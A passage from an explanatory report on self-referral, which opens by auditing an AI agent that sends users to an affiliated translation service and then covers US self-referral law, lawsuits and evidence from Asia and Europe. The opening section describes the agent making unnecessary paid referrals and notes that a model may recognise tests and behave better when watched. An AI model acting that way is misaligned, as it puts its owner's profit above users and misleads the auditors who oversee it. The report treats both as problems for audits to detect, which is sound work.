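The agent referred 270 documents to the affiliate, 111 of them unnecessarily. The tie accounts for a net 48 of those 111, which cost users $1,920. The other 63 would probably have happened without the tie, so preventing them would require a better agent rather than a change in ownership. The tie also led to 12 more referrals that users needed, so removing it without improving the agent's judgement would leave some users with inadequate translations.

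Blind grading limits how much graders' mistakes distort the comparison. If graders misjudged 10 per cent of cases in each direction, they would count about 116 unnecessary referrals with the tie and 71 without it. The difference would be about 44, close to the true 48. If they knew which referrals earned a commission, they might judge those more harshly, and the errors would no longer mostly cancel out.

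### What can defeat an audit

A paired test can't remove a tie that the company trained into the model. Suppose the company rewarded the model during training for choosing the company's translation service. Deleting every mention of ownership from the instructions wouldn't undo that training, so the agent would make the same choices in both runs. The test would show no effect, and any unnecessary referrals caused by the training would be counted among the 63 that seemed unrelated to the tie.

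Comparing the agent with models from unaffiliated companies can reveal a tendency to make unnecessary referrals, though those models differ in other ways too. A better test would compare the agent with a copy trained without the suspect rewards or data. Usually only the agent's developer could make that copy, and retraining a large model is expensive.

A model may also recognize a test, perhaps because an invented letter from a cousin looks too tidy or the same document arrives with an unusual set of tools. If the model then behaves better, the audit will underestimate the problem. Auditors can make tests harder to detect by running real tasks, from users who have agreed to take part, through the ordinary product. They can also compare the results with the agent's referral rate in everyday use. A large gap on similar tasks would be a warning sign.

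Personalization also makes unnecessary referrals harder to detect. An agent may refer a user more often because of past purchases or signs of wealth, as many models did in Wu and colleagues' flight test, but a new test account has no such history. In TourMart, the effect was 14.5 percentage points when the travel agent had the best information about travellers' preferences, zero when it had moderately good information, and 6.5 points when it had the least. Each group had only 42 to 55 pairs, so the pattern may be chance. An auditor could build accounts with different histories or, with permission, replay a real user's task with that user's saved history.

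Auditors may also lack an agreed standard of need. The Zurich study had national guidelines and four dentists who agreed, but there is no comparable guideline for deciding whether a contract needs a $40 human check. The auditor should write down the standard before seeing any results and have several people grade each case. If the graders disagree, the auditor can report a range, from the number of cases that all of them considered unnecessary to the number that at least one did.

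Outsiders usually can't see an AI agent's logs or its provider's contracts. GAO could study thousands of doctors because Medicare keeps the claims it pays. No single payer holds similar records for AI agents. A researcher with an ordinary account can submit test documents and see the answers, but may not learn which tools the agent considered or what the provider earned.

### The records an auditor would need

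To investigate all three findings, an auditor would need the following from the company:

- **A log of each task.** It should contain the user's request and documents, the company's instructions, the tools on offer with their order, descriptions and prices, every tool call and its result, the final answer, and the amount charged. Each call to an affiliated service should carry the kind of marker that Medicare's bills lack.
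- **Ownership records and contracts.** These should cover commissions, discounts, minimum-volume deals and payments through other companies, with the dates on which each began and changed. Without the dates, a before-and-after comparison is impossible.
- **Saved versions of the whole agent.** The model alone isn't enough, because the instructions, tool list and any software that ranks the tools can also favour an affiliate. The auditor needs to be able to run each version with the tie removed.
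- **Training records.** These should show which behaviour the company rewarded, whether any measure of success included sales, and whether affiliates supplied training material or test questions.
- **What happened afterwards.** Refunds, complaints and repeated work can help graders identify both unnecessary referrals and cases where the agent should have referred the user but didn't.

Much of this material is confidential, and users' documents may contain medical or legal secrets, so an auditor could work on the company's own systems and publish only totals. The auditor should still choose the sample of tasks, because the company could otherwise leave out the borderline cases, where unnecessary referrals are most likely.

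## What do the US self-referral laws forbid, and how are they enforced?

Under the Stark law, the main US law against self-referral, Medicare may not pay for certain services if the doctor who ordered them has a forbidden financial tie to the supplier. This applies even if the patient needed the service and the doctor wasn't thinking about money. The law therefore doesn't require proof that the tie caused an unnecessary referral, which is difficult to establish.

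Two other laws supplement the self-referral laws. The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to pay for referrals, and the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses and rewards insiders who sue on its behalf.

### What the Stark law forbids

Congress passed the law, named after Representative Pete Stark, in 1989 for laboratory tests, and extended it to many other services in 1993. The text, in the Social Security Administration's *Limitation on Certain Physician Referrals*, bars the doctor from making the referral and bars the business that receives it from billing anyone for the service. The ban applies when all of these conditions hold:

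1. The person making the referral is a doctor.
2. The doctor or an immediate family member has a financial relationship with the business. This includes shares, loans and stakes held through another company, as well as pay of any kind, in cash or in kind.
3. The doctor refers a patient to the business. Requesting a test counts, and so does writing a plan of care that includes the service.
4. The service belongs to one of twelve listed categories, which include laboratory tests, imaging, physical therapy, radiotherapy, outpatient drugs and hospital care. Ordinary office visits aren't listed.
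5. Medicare would otherwise pay for the service.
6. No exception applies.

A radiologist who orders a scan during a consultation that another doctor requested isn't making a referral under the law. The same is true of pathologists ordering laboratory tests and radiation oncologists ordering radiotherapy. These specialists usually depend on other doctors to send them patients, so they have less opportunity to create demand.

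A referral can break the rule even if nobody intended to break it. Medicare then owes nothing for the service, and the business has to return any money it has already collected. Fines apply only to people who knew, or should have known, that they were breaking the law. The statute sets these at up to $15,000 for each improperly billed service and up to $100,000 for a scheme to get round the ban, before adjustment for inflation.

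### Why there are so many exceptions

Any salary counts as a financial relationship, so if the law had no exceptions, doctors employed by a hospital couldn't admit Medicare patients there. Congress therefore exempted arrangements it considered useful or unlikely to distort advice.

The in-office exception lets a practice provide most listed services itself, so that a patient can have a blood test or an X-ray without a second trip. A doctor in the practice must perform or supervise the service, usually in a building where the practice also sees patients, and the practice or a business it wholly owns must bill for it. For MRI, CT and PET scans, the doctor must also tell the patient in writing that other suppliers are available and provide a list.

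Doctors who practise together can refer patients to one another and share equipment. To qualify as a group practice, they have to provide at least 75 per cent of the group's patient consultations themselves and agree in advance how to divide income and overheads. Each doctor may receive a share of the overall profits, provided the share isn't directly related to their own referrals. This reduces the reward for each referral but doesn't remove it, because every scan still adds to the group's profits.

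The employment exception allows a hospital to pay its doctors for identifiable work at fair market value, which leaves no extra money to buy referrals. The pay can't depend on the volume or value of their referrals, and the job has to make commercial sense even if they refer nobody. The hospital can pay a bonus for work the doctor performs personally.

Leases and many service contracts must also be at fair market value. For office rent, the statute excludes any extra value that comes from being close to a source of referrals. A laboratory therefore can't justify paying a doctor double the usual rent because many patients pass its door.

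Some ownership is also allowed. Doctors can hold shares in large listed companies, where one referral hardly affects their dividends, and can own certain rural businesses that might otherwise not exist. They can own a stake in a whole hospital, but not in a single department. Congress closed this exception to hospitals that had no doctor-owners or no Medicare agreement at the end of 2010, and limited the growth of hospitals that still qualified.

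The newest major exceptions, which Medicare officials added in 2020, cover value-based arrangements, in which doctors and hospitals work together to improve care or control its cost. For example, a hospital might want to pay independent surgeons $200 each time they follow a checklist that prevents infections after hip operations. The payment could fail the ordinary test because surgeons would earn more by bringing more patients to the hospital.

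The 2020 rules can allow such payments without requiring fair market value. The conditions are lightest when the participating organizations bear the full financial risk of the patients' care, because they lose money on unnecessary treatment. Somewhat stricter conditions apply when the doctor could lose at least 10 per cent of the payment, and the strictest apply when nobody bears financial risk. None of the exceptions allows payments for withholding necessary care.

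### One surgeon and a knee scan

Suppose five orthopaedic surgeons practise together in a city, and one of them owns 10 per cent of an MRI centre across town. She sends a Medicare patient there for a knee scan, and Medicare pays the centre $400.

The ban applies because she is a doctor with an ownership interest in the centre, she made the referral, MRI is a listed service and Medicare paid. The in-office exception doesn't apply, because her practice neither uses the centre's building nor bills for the scan. The centre isn't a publicly traded company, a rural business or a hospital, and the exceptions for salaries and leases don't cover ownership. The centre therefore has to return the $400, even if the scan found a torn cartilage and she would have chosen that centre anyway.

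Now suppose she sells her stake and her practice installs its own scanner. One of the partners supervises the scans, the practice bills for them, and patients get the written notice listing other suppliers. The surgeons divide the profits equally. If the practice meets the other requirements for a group, its scans are legal.

If each scan makes $300 in profit, the surgeon used to receive $30 for a referral to the centre, which the law forbids, and now receives $60 for a referral down the hall, which the law permits. Much of the self-referral that GAO measured in its imaging reports was probably of the permitted kind.

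### Kickbacks and false claims

The Anti-Kickback Statute covers far more people than the Stark law. It forbids anyone to "knowingly and willfully" offer or pay something of value to bring in business paid for by a federal health programme, or to ask for or accept such a payment. A violation is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Since 2010, prosecutors haven't had to show that the defendant knew about this particular statute, but they still have to prove that the defendant acted knowingly and wilfully.

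The wider coverage matters when a drug company helps pay patients' costs. Judge Kayatta describes the government's allegations in one such case, *United States v. Regeneron Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2025). Regeneron made an eye drug that cost $1,850 per injection, and Medicare patients had to pay 20 per cent of the price. The government says the company gave more than $60 million to a charity that covered these costs, so patients had little reason to consider a much cheaper drug that doctors could also use. If no money went to a doctor, the Stark law wouldn't apply, but the payments could still be kickbacks.

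The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly bills the government falsely or causes someone else to do so. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A hospital violates the Act if it knowingly bills Medicare for a service provided on a referral the Stark law forbids. It can also violate the Act by discovering an overpayment and keeping the money.

| | Stark law | Anti-Kickback Statute | False Claims Act |
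|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Doctors and the businesses they refer to | Anyone who pays or accepts a kickback | Anyone responsible for a false bill |
| Services covered | Twelve categories under Medicare | Anything a federal health programme pays for | Anything billed to the federal government |
| Intent | Not needed for the basic violation | Knowing and wilful | Knowing or reckless |
| Main consequence | Medicare's money goes back | Prison and fines | Triple damages and a penalty for each claim |

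A private person can sue under the False Claims Act in the government's name, which is called a *qui tam* suit. Most people who do this are current or former insiders. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the government investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, the person who sued can continue alone. If the suit succeeds, that person usually receives between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered.

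### The Tuomey case

In the early 2000s, specialists in Sumter, South Carolina, were planning to perform more procedures in their own offices or at independent surgery centres instead of at Tuomey Healthcare System, a non-profit hospital. A hospital earns a separate fee for the use of its rooms, equipment and nurses when a surgeon operates there, and Tuomey stood to lose millions of dollars in these fees.

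Tuomey offered the specialists part-time jobs, and 19 of them signed. The ten-year contracts required the doctors to perform their outpatient procedures at Tuomey's facilities. The hospital collected the fees for the doctors' own work and paid each doctor a salary that rose or fell with the previous year's collections. It added a bonus of 80 per cent of the current year's collections, a smaller bonus for quality, and benefits. The hospital was paying the doctors more than their own work brought in, which made commercial sense only if it also counted the fees it earned from their referrals.

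Michael Drakeford, an orthopaedic surgeon, refused to sign. He and the hospital, Tuomey, jointly consulted Kevin McAnaney, a former government lawyer who had helped write the Stark regulations. McAnaney warned that the contracts raised serious problems under the Stark law. Tuomey ended his involvement and relied on other lawyers who considered the contracts legal.

Drakeford sued in 2005, and the government later joined the case. At the first trial, in 2010, the jury, which hadn't heard McAnaney's evidence, found that Tuomey had broken the Stark law but not the False Claims Act. The judge ordered a new trial on the False Claims Act. In the meantime, he told Tuomey to pay about $45 million for the Stark violations, but an appeals court overturned the payment order in 2012.

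The second jury did hear McAnaney. In May 2013, it found that Tuomey had knowingly submitted 21,730 false claims, for which Medicare had paid $39,313,065. The judge tripled the damages and added the minimum penalty of $5,500 for each claim:

3 × $39,313,065 + 21,730 × $5,500 = $237,454,195.

An average claim of about $1,800 therefore cost the hospital about $10,900. None of this required proof that any patient had received an unnecessary operation.

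The appeals court upheld the judgment in July 2015, but Tuomey couldn't easily pay it. In October, the Justice Department announced a $72.4 million settlement, under which Palmetto Health, a larger health system, would buy the hospital. Drakeford received about $18.1 million. The hospital's former chief executive, Ralph Cox, agreed in 2016 to pay $1 million and stay out of federal health programmes for four years.

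Part of the government's case would be weaker today. The government argued that the doctors' pay varied with their referrals, because each procedure raised both the doctor's bonus and the hospital's fee. Under the 2020 rules, a bonus for a doctor's personal work doesn't break the law merely because the hospital also earns a fee. The hospital would still have to explain why it paid the doctors so much.

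### Halifax and Community Health Network

Halifax Hospital Medical Center in Florida settled a similar case for $85 million in March 2014. According to the Justice Department, the hospital paid six cancer doctors bonuses based partly on the value of the drugs and tests they ordered, and paid three neurosurgeons more than fair market value. Elin Baklid-Kunz, who worked in the hospital's compliance department, brought the case in 2009 and received $20.8 million.

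Community Health Network, a hospital group in Indianapolis, agreed in December 2023 to pay $345 million to settle a case over its pay to doctors. The Justice Department alleged that the group had recruited specialists for their referrals, paid some of them up to double what they had earned in private practice, and tied some bonuses to referral targets. Managers had hired an outside firm to check whether the salaries were fair but, according to the government, gave it false figures. Thomas Fischer, the group's former chief financial officer, had sued in 2014.

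Both settlements resolved allegations without a trial verdict. They also show that a pay formula, or a gap between a doctor's salary and the income from the doctor's own work, can provide a lot of evidence that doesn't appear in Medicare bills.

### Who brings the cases?

Insiders start most False Claims Act cases, including about three-quarters of the new ones in fiscal year 2025. They filed a record 1,297 suits, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The government opened 401 investigations of its own, as Hontos, DeLong and colleagues report in *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Set New Record* (2026).

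Settlements and judgments in 2025 came to $6.888 billion, including more than $5.7 billion from health care. The TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* attributes $5.34 billion of the total, or 78 per cent, to suits brought by insiders. Of this, $2.29 billion came from cases the government had declined to take over.

The TAF Coalition, which campaigns for whistleblowers, notes in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* that the total includes judgments still on appeal, such as a verdict of about $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen. Without that verdict, insider suits would account for about 70 per cent of the money. The total also covers every kind of fraud against the government, so it doesn't show how much enforcement concerns self-referral.

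The cases can take many years. Drakeford's lasted ten years from suit to settlement, Fischer's about nine and Baklid-Kunz's about five. A kickback case that began in 2012 and involved nearly $6 million was still on appeal when Scudder wrote the opinion in *Stop Illinois Health Care Fraud, LLC v. Asif Sayeed* (2024). One year's recoveries therefore come mostly from older suits, as Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026) points out, and a record number of filings won't produce a matching amount of money for years, if ever.

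The Stark law requires businesses to report their owners and the doctors they pay, or face fines of up to $10,000 a day. But a list of names doesn't show what the money was for. In all three hospital cases, the person who sued had inside knowledge, and Drakeford had been offered one of the contracts himself. Nineteen other doctors signed similar contracts and profited, so an arrangement may go unreported if everyone who understands it benefits.

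### Could the courts end insider suits?

Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they had given Medicare false diagnoses to get higher payments. Her case has become the main test of whether any insider can sue in the government's name, although it isn't about self-referral.

In 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case. She ruled that insiders who bring these suits exercise enough federal power to count as officers of the United States. The Constitution requires the president, a court or a department head to appoint such officers, and none of them had appointed Zafirov.

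The Eleventh Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026. Judge Branch explained in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026) that an officer holds a continuing position, whereas an insider's role ends with the case, brings at most one reward and can't pass to a replacement. The court didn't decide whether insider suits take too much power from the president, and sent that question back to Mizelle.

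Every appeals court that has ruled on the issue has upheld the whistleblower suits, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026), but the firm expects the issue to reach the Supreme Court. Three justices, Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, expressed doubts about the suits in 2023. The defendants in Zafirov's case had until 30 November 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* describes two appeals in which other companies raise similar objections, including Janssen's, which the Third Circuit has referred to mediation.

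A Fifth Circuit ruling on 13 November may help defenders of the suits, because it is harder to argue that the president has lost control of a suit when the government can easily stop it. The government had declined to take over an insider's case about a COVID-19 vaccine trial, then changed its mind and asked the court to dismiss it. Judge Willett upheld the dismissal in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.* (2026), writing that the claims remain the government's to control.

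If the Supreme Court struck down insider suits, the Stark law would survive and the government could still sue. But the government would need far more investigators to replace the cases insiders now bring, and another way to learn what the contracts contain.

### Did the kickback cause the claim?

A kickback is a crime even if it doesn't change anyone's decision. Recovering money under the False Claims Act is harder. Congress declared in 2010 that a claim "resulting from" a kickback is false under that act, but courts disagree about what "resulting from" requires.

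The Third Circuit ruled in 2018 that the government has to show only a link between the kickback and the claim, such as a bill for a patient who was exposed to an illegal recommendation. The Eighth, Sixth and First Circuits have since required proof that the claim would not have included the service without the kickback. In the Regeneron case, Kayatta relied on the ordinary meaning of "resulting from". He also wrote that the criminal law protects patients from doctors whose judgement is clouded, while the False Claims Act mainly returns money to the government.

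Suppose a doctor who takes kickbacks prescribes a drug 100 times and would have prescribed it 80 of those times anyway. All 100 claims could be false under the Third Circuit's approach, but only 20 would be under the First Circuit's, and the government would have to prove which ones.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the Sixth Circuit case in October 2023, as Foley & Lardner's *Anti-Kickback Statute Premised False Claims Cases* notes, and the disagreement continues. The government is also trying to avoid the question by now arguing, according to LexBlog, that Regeneron's drug claims were false because each one certified that nobody had broken the kickback law. Akin's *Circuit Split Regarding But-For Causation in False Claims Act/Anti-Kickback Act Cases* (2025) discusses whether this argument provides a separate basis for liability. If it does, the stricter test will matter much less.

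Stark cases avoid the problem, because Medicare may not pay for a forbidden referral whatever the reason for it.

### Is strict liability too harsh?

Critics say the Stark law can punish a clerical mistake as severely as a bribe. Suppose a surgeon rents an office from a hospital at a fair price, but nobody signs the lease. Over the following year, the surgeon refers patients to the hospital, and their care there costs Medicare $600,000. The hospital could owe the full amount, even though the rent was fair and the patients needed the care.

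Judge James Wynn, who joined in upholding the Tuomey judgment, wrote that for well-intentioned providers the law had become "a booby trap rigged with strict liability". Hospitals spend heavily on lawyers and appraisers to avoid violating it. Critics argue that the fear of a mistake has also discouraged hospitals from paying independent doctors for useful work, such as following up with patients after they go home.

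Congress and Medicare officials have accepted some of this criticism. Since 2018, the statute has allowed the parties to collect missing signatures within 90 days, use several documents together as the written contract, and continue an expired lease on the same terms. Hospitals that report their own violations can negotiate a smaller repayment. The value-based exceptions were meant to make cooperation easier.

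Supporters of strict liability reply that intent is often too difficult to prove. A doctor who owns part of a laboratory can say that it was a sensible investment and that its tests are excellent, and both may be true. Hanlester Network had sold shares in laboratories to doctors who could refer patients to them. In 1995, an appeals court ruled for most of its organizers because the government hadn't proved that they knew they were breaking the kickback law. Congress later relaxed that requirement, but prosecutors still need evidence of what people were thinking. In the Tuomey case, the first jury found a Stark violation without finding that the hospital had acted knowingly. The second jury found that it had, after hearing from a lawyer whose warning the hospital had ignored, but most cases don't have such a witness.

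Triple damages also require knowledge or recklessness, so an honest mistake should lead only to repayment. Repayment alone can be a large sum, because it may cover a year of hospital care. A hospital facing a possible judgment several times larger may settle even if it thinks it would win.

Strict liability is easiest to justify for ownership, because a doctor can find out before making a referral whether they own part of an imaging centre. Pay is harder to judge. Two competent appraisers may disagree about what a neurosurgeon's work is worth, and a jury may not decide between them until ten years after the hospital signed the contract.

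## Did banning self-referral or separating prescribing from selling reduce unneeded care?

The Stark law probably prevented some unneeded care, but there is no good estimate of how much. The evidence on drugs is better, because several Asian governments tried to stop doctors from selling the medicines they prescribe. Doctors who lost the profit on drugs generally prescribed less, but many doctors found ways to keep the profit.

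### Why the Stark law is hard to evaluate

To measure the law's effect, a researcher would need to compare doctors it covered with similar doctors it didn't. But Medicare's ban on self-referral to laboratories took effect nationwide on 1 January 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004), so no states started later. Privately insured patients aren't a clean comparison either, because a doctor who sells a share in a laboratory to comply with the Medicare rule also stops profiting from testing private patients.

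Researchers have documented the growth of services in doctors' own offices, where the in-office exception allows self-referral. Chen, Gertler and Yang (2013), in *Moral Hazard and Economies of Scope in Physician Ownership*, report that 27 per cent of physician groups expanded their in-office imaging over about two decades, and that Medicare's spending on imaging grew by about 13 per cent a year, with over two-thirds of that spending going to services in doctors' offices. Harlow (2007), in *Diagnostic imaging and self-referral in California*, describes research on one insurer's records from 2004, which found that self-referral for MRI, CT and PET scans was "surprisingly common", with much of it fitting the Stark exceptions.

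The law may still have achieved something. Scanners became cheaper over the same period, so many practices might have bought them anyway. Without the law, doctors might have owned both scanners in their offices and shares in imaging centres.

### Maryland took the scanners away

Maryland's 1993 self-referral ban applies regardless of who pays for the care, and only practices made up entirely of radiologists may use its in-office exception for MRI, CT and radiotherapy. The state didn't enforce this for years, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Maryland court upholds self-referral ban*. Some orthopaedic practices interpreted the law differently and bought MRI machines, which they had to give up after the state's highest court ruled against them in January 2011.

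The ruling let researchers study what happens when doctors lose a scanner, rather than the usual case of doctors gaining one. For the Maryland Health Care Commission's *Study on Maryland's Self-Referral Statute* (2015), the consultancy Braid-Forbes Health Research analyzed five of these practices. The table shows MRI scans per 100 patients before and after the ruling, including scans done outside the practice.

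| Practices | Private insurance, 2010 | Private insurance, 2012 | Medicare, 2010 | Medicare, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up their machines | 31.3 | 30.6 | 27.7 | 26.4 |
| Similar practices without machines | 26.9 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 24.8 |
| Other orthopaedists | 25.1 | 23.0 | No data | No data |

The former owners ordered more scans than the other practices both before and after the ruling. Their rate for privately insured patients fell by about as much as the rate at similar practices. After the consultants adjusted for patients' age, sex and insurance, only one of the five practices had scanned Medicare patients at a significantly higher rate while it owned a machine, and two had scanned private patients at a significantly lower rate.

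This supports the suggestion from Ohsfeldt and colleagues' research that doctors who already order many scans are more likely to buy scanners. But a year may be too short for doctors to change their habits. Gaining a scanner seems to have a faster effect. HealthExec reports that Laurence Baker's research in *Health Affairs* found that scanning jumped once orthopaedists and neurologists began to bill for MRI. One of the five Maryland practices also billed for no MRI scans in 2010, so it may have shut down its scanner before the ruling.

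The statewide figures don't show much effect either. In 2008, Medicare patients in Maryland had 8.6 of these scans per 100 people, compared with 9.4 nationally. By 2012 the figures were 9.0 and 9.2, so the gap had almost closed.

Hospitals can still refer patients to facilities they own. Maryland's Health Services Cost Review Commission (2018), which sets hospital prices, reported that cancer care was moving from doctors' practices into hospital outpatient departments, in Maryland and nationally. Its staff still advised against lifting the self-referral ban while providers earned a fee for each service. They would consider a narrow exception for some cancer treatment if providers' pay no longer depended on volume.

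### Hospitals that doctors own

In 2010 Congress restricted new and expanding physician-owned hospitals. Owners say doctors run efficient, specialized hospitals. Critics say the owners choose the most profitable patients and operate too often.

The evidence is mixed. *Access, quality, and costs of care at physician owned hospitals in the United States* (Blumenthal et al., 2015) compared 219 physician-owned hospitals with 1,967 others. Patients at the physician-owned hospitals were about a year younger on average but had similar numbers of chronic diseases. Death rates, readmissions and costs for common conditions were also similar.

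Jean Mitchell's 2008 study of injured workers in Oklahoma found that doctors who acquired a stake in a specialist hospital began to perform more back surgery and order more tests, while doctors without a stake did not. Nallamothu and colleagues reported in 2007 that procedures to open or bypass blocked heart arteries increased faster in areas where a specialist heart hospital opened.

These findings are compatible because Blumenthal and colleagues measured what happened to patients once they were in hospital, and a hospital can perform an operation cheaply and well even if the patient didn't need it. The 2010 limit may have prevented some unnecessary surgery while also keeping out some competent competitors. It didn't change existing owners' incentives, so counting operations at their hospitals wouldn't reveal its effect.

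### Taiwan's pharmacist exception

Drug sales are the clearest test of structural separation, a rule that an adviser may not own, or be paid by, the supplier. One person can easily prescribe a drug and another sell it, and insurance records often show who did each.

Until 1997, most Taiwanese doctors sold drugs from their own clinics. The national insurer paid a set price, manufacturers charged much less, and clinics kept the difference, unofficially estimated at half of the drug fee. Patients received drugs at about 97 per cent of visits. In March 1997 the government began to ban doctors from dispensing, one area at a time. It raised the consultation fee by 25 Taiwan dollars (about 80 US cents) to make up for the lost income. After protests from doctors, it also allowed a clinic to keep selling drugs if it employed a pharmacist.

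Insurance claims from the first four cities, compared with claims from two cities that hadn't yet started, show that under this concession, prescribing and drug spending barely changed at clinics that hired a pharmacist. At clinics without one in Taipei and Kaohsiung, the share of visits that ended with no prescription rose from 4.7 to 20.9 per cent within months, and drug spending per visit was 12 per cent lower than the trend in the comparison cities would predict. At clinics without one in Chiayi and Taichung, which started a year later, the share rose from 3.9 to 32.6 per cent, and drug spending was 36 per cent lower than predicted.

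Clinics chose whether to hire a pharmacist, so the ones that gave up drug sales may have differed from the rest, though both kinds of clinic had prescribed at similar rates before the ban. The clinics that stopped selling drugs didn't make up the income by ordering significantly more tests or arranging more visits. But total spending per visit didn't fall significantly, partly because the government now paid doctors more for consultations and pharmacists more for dispensing.

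More than 60 per cent of clinics in the four cities hired a pharmacist. Chen, Gertler and Yang explain which ones would do so with a simple condition. A clinic gains by hiring if

N > F / g,

where N is its number of patients, F the fixed cost of a pharmacy and g the extra profit per patient from continuing to sell drugs. Suppose a clinic collects $3.30 in drug fees per visit and half of that is profit. If a pharmacist costs $625 a month, the average salary when the reform began, hiring one pays off above about 380 visits a month. At $1,870, the average four years later, it pays off above about 1,130.

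Clinics responded to the condition roughly as one would expect. After the reform, about 10 per cent of clinics in Taipei and Kaohsiung with fewer than 400 visits a month employed a pharmacist, compared with 95 per cent of those with 2,000 or more. The exception therefore protected the doctors who sold the most drugs.

Chen, Gertler and Yang also estimated the effect across Taiwan up to 2000. Among clinics that had no pharmacy at the start, drug spending fell by 5.2 per cent. This average includes the nearly 40 per cent of those clinics that later added a pharmacy, which helps to explain why the fall is so much smaller than in the early results. Diagnostic testing rose slightly, unlike in the first cities. Across all clinics, drug spending fell by 1.7 per cent and total spending by 0.5 per cent.

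Some doctors in Taiwan kept the profit from dispensing without employing a pharmacist in the clinic by opening a pharmacy next door and putting a pharmacist in charge. The law allowed this because a pharmacist had to manage a pharmacy but didn't have to own it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pharmacist Workforce at Primary Care Clinics* that these doctors could collect both the government's reward for sending prescriptions outside and the pharmacy's dispensing fee. About a third of Taiwan's pharmacies operated this way in 2006. A decade later, 52.1 per cent of clinics employed their own pharmacists.

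### South Korea and the price of doctors' consent

South Korea made the separation stricter. Doctors there had earned much of their income from selling drugs, which brought in more than 40 per cent of revenue in many clinics. A reform in 2000 aimed to remove this profit by leaving prescribing to doctors and dispensing to pharmacists (Kwon 2003, *Pharmaceutical reform and physician strikes in Korea*). Doctors responded with four general strikes, each lasting more than a week. To settle the dispute, the government raised their fees by as much as 44 per cent, according to Chen, Lee and colleagues.

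The Korean reform reduced antibiotic prescribing more for viral illness, which antibiotics don't treat, than for bacterial illness, which they can. The share of viral cases in which doctors prescribed antibiotics fell from 80.8 to 72.8 per cent, according to *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing*, an official summary of research by Park and colleagues. For bacterial cases, the share fell from 91.6 to 89.7 per cent.

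This is some of the best evidence that separating prescribing from selling can reduce unneeded care, not just care in general. But doctors who no longer sold antibiotics still prescribed them to nearly three-quarters of patients with a viral illness, perhaps because the doctors were used to prescribing them and patients expected them.

Antibiotic use fell much further in later years. *Antibiotic control policies in South Korea, 2000-2013* reports that the share of patients receiving antibiotics for acute upper respiratory infections, such as colds, fell from 72.9 per cent in 2002 to 42.7 per cent in 2013. But the government had also begun to review antibiotic use and publish the results, so separating prescribing from selling can't account for the whole drop. Resistance to antibiotics didn't fall significantly.

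Korea's drug spending didn't fall either. Drugs rose from 22 per cent of health spending in 1999 to 28.7 per cent in 2006, according to *The Effects of Cost Containment and Price Policies on Pharmaceutical Expenditure*. An ageing population and new drugs could explain much of the increase. Doctors who no longer profited from a drug's margin may also have switched to more expensive brands, so spending could rise even if they wrote fewer unnecessary prescriptions.

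### Where doctors still sell drugs

Japan relied mainly on payment incentives rather than a ban to separate prescribing from selling. The government paid doctors more when they sent a prescription to an outside pharmacy and less when they filled it themselves. *Prescription, Dispensation, and Generic Medicine Replacement Ratios* reports little evidence that the resulting separation reduced medicine costs.

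In *Experts' Agency Problems*, Iizuka (2007) studied how Japanese doctors chose among drugs for high blood pressure. Doctors were more likely to choose a drug when it earned them a larger mark-up, but they were even more sensitive to what the patient would have to pay. As the inducement model assumes, profit influenced doctors without making them indifferent to patients. The study did not examine whether patients needed a drug at all.

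Swiss cantons differ on whether doctors may sell drugs. Kaiser and Schmid (2016), in *Does Physician Dispensing Increase Drug Expenditures?*, used these differences to estimate that letting doctors dispense raises drug costs by about 30 per cent per patient. *Physician drug dispensing in Switzerland* compared patients within the canton of Zurich, where many doctors dispense and many don't. Patients who bought their drugs mainly from doctors used more drugs and more of the doctors' other services.

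Those patients also used more generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of branded ones. This could be a benefit of letting doctors sell drugs, since it gives them more reason to learn what drugs cost. But Swiss price rules allow doctors to earn higher mark-ups on generics, so they may have chosen generics for the profit and saved patients money by coincidence.

### China removed the profit but kept the hospital pharmacy

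Chinese public hospitals used to sell drugs for up to 15 per cent more than they paid for them. The government began to abolish this mark-up in 2009, starting with small local clinics, and had abolished it in all public hospitals by late 2017. The hospitals could still sell drugs, but officially only at cost. This reform is weaker than separating hospitals from pharmacies, and it doesn't by itself stop drug companies from paying doctors kickbacks.

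Fu, Li and Yip (2018) found in *Intended and unintended impacts of price changes for drugs and medical services* that drug spending at county hospitals fell after the change, but spending on medical services rose and total spending hardly moved. The rise was partly deliberate, because the government had raised service fees to replace the hospitals' lost drug income. But spending on tests and medical supplies also rose at the hospitals that had depended most on drug sales, which the government hadn't intended. Patients may have received unnecessary tests instead of unnecessary drugs.

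### Why some separations failed

Taiwan provides the clearest contrast because the same rule applied to doctors in the same cities. Doctors who stopped earning money from drugs wrote fewer prescriptions, while those who kept the income prescribed as before. The law required someone other than the doctor to dispense the drugs, but doctors could comply by employing a pharmacist and still keep the profit. The in-office exception to the Stark law has the same weakness.

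Large sellers also have the strongest incentive to avoid these rules, because a busy practice can spread the fixed cost of hiring a pharmacist or buying a scanner over many patients. An exception that seems minor by the number of clinics using it can therefore cover most of the sales.

A rule can reduce the sales it targets and still save little money if the adviser can sell something else, as Chinese hospitals could with tests. The evidence of a shift to tests in Taiwan is mixed, perhaps because clinics there performed them at only about 3 per cent of visits and had less scope to expand them.

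Maryland is harder to explain, because the practices did lose their machines but their doctors still ordered more scans than others. If they had bought the machines because they already ordered many scans, losing them would have made little difference. Slow-changing habits are a less convincing explanation because prescribing in Taiwan changed within months, although choosing a scan may be a more settled habit than handing out cold medicine.

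### What patients lose

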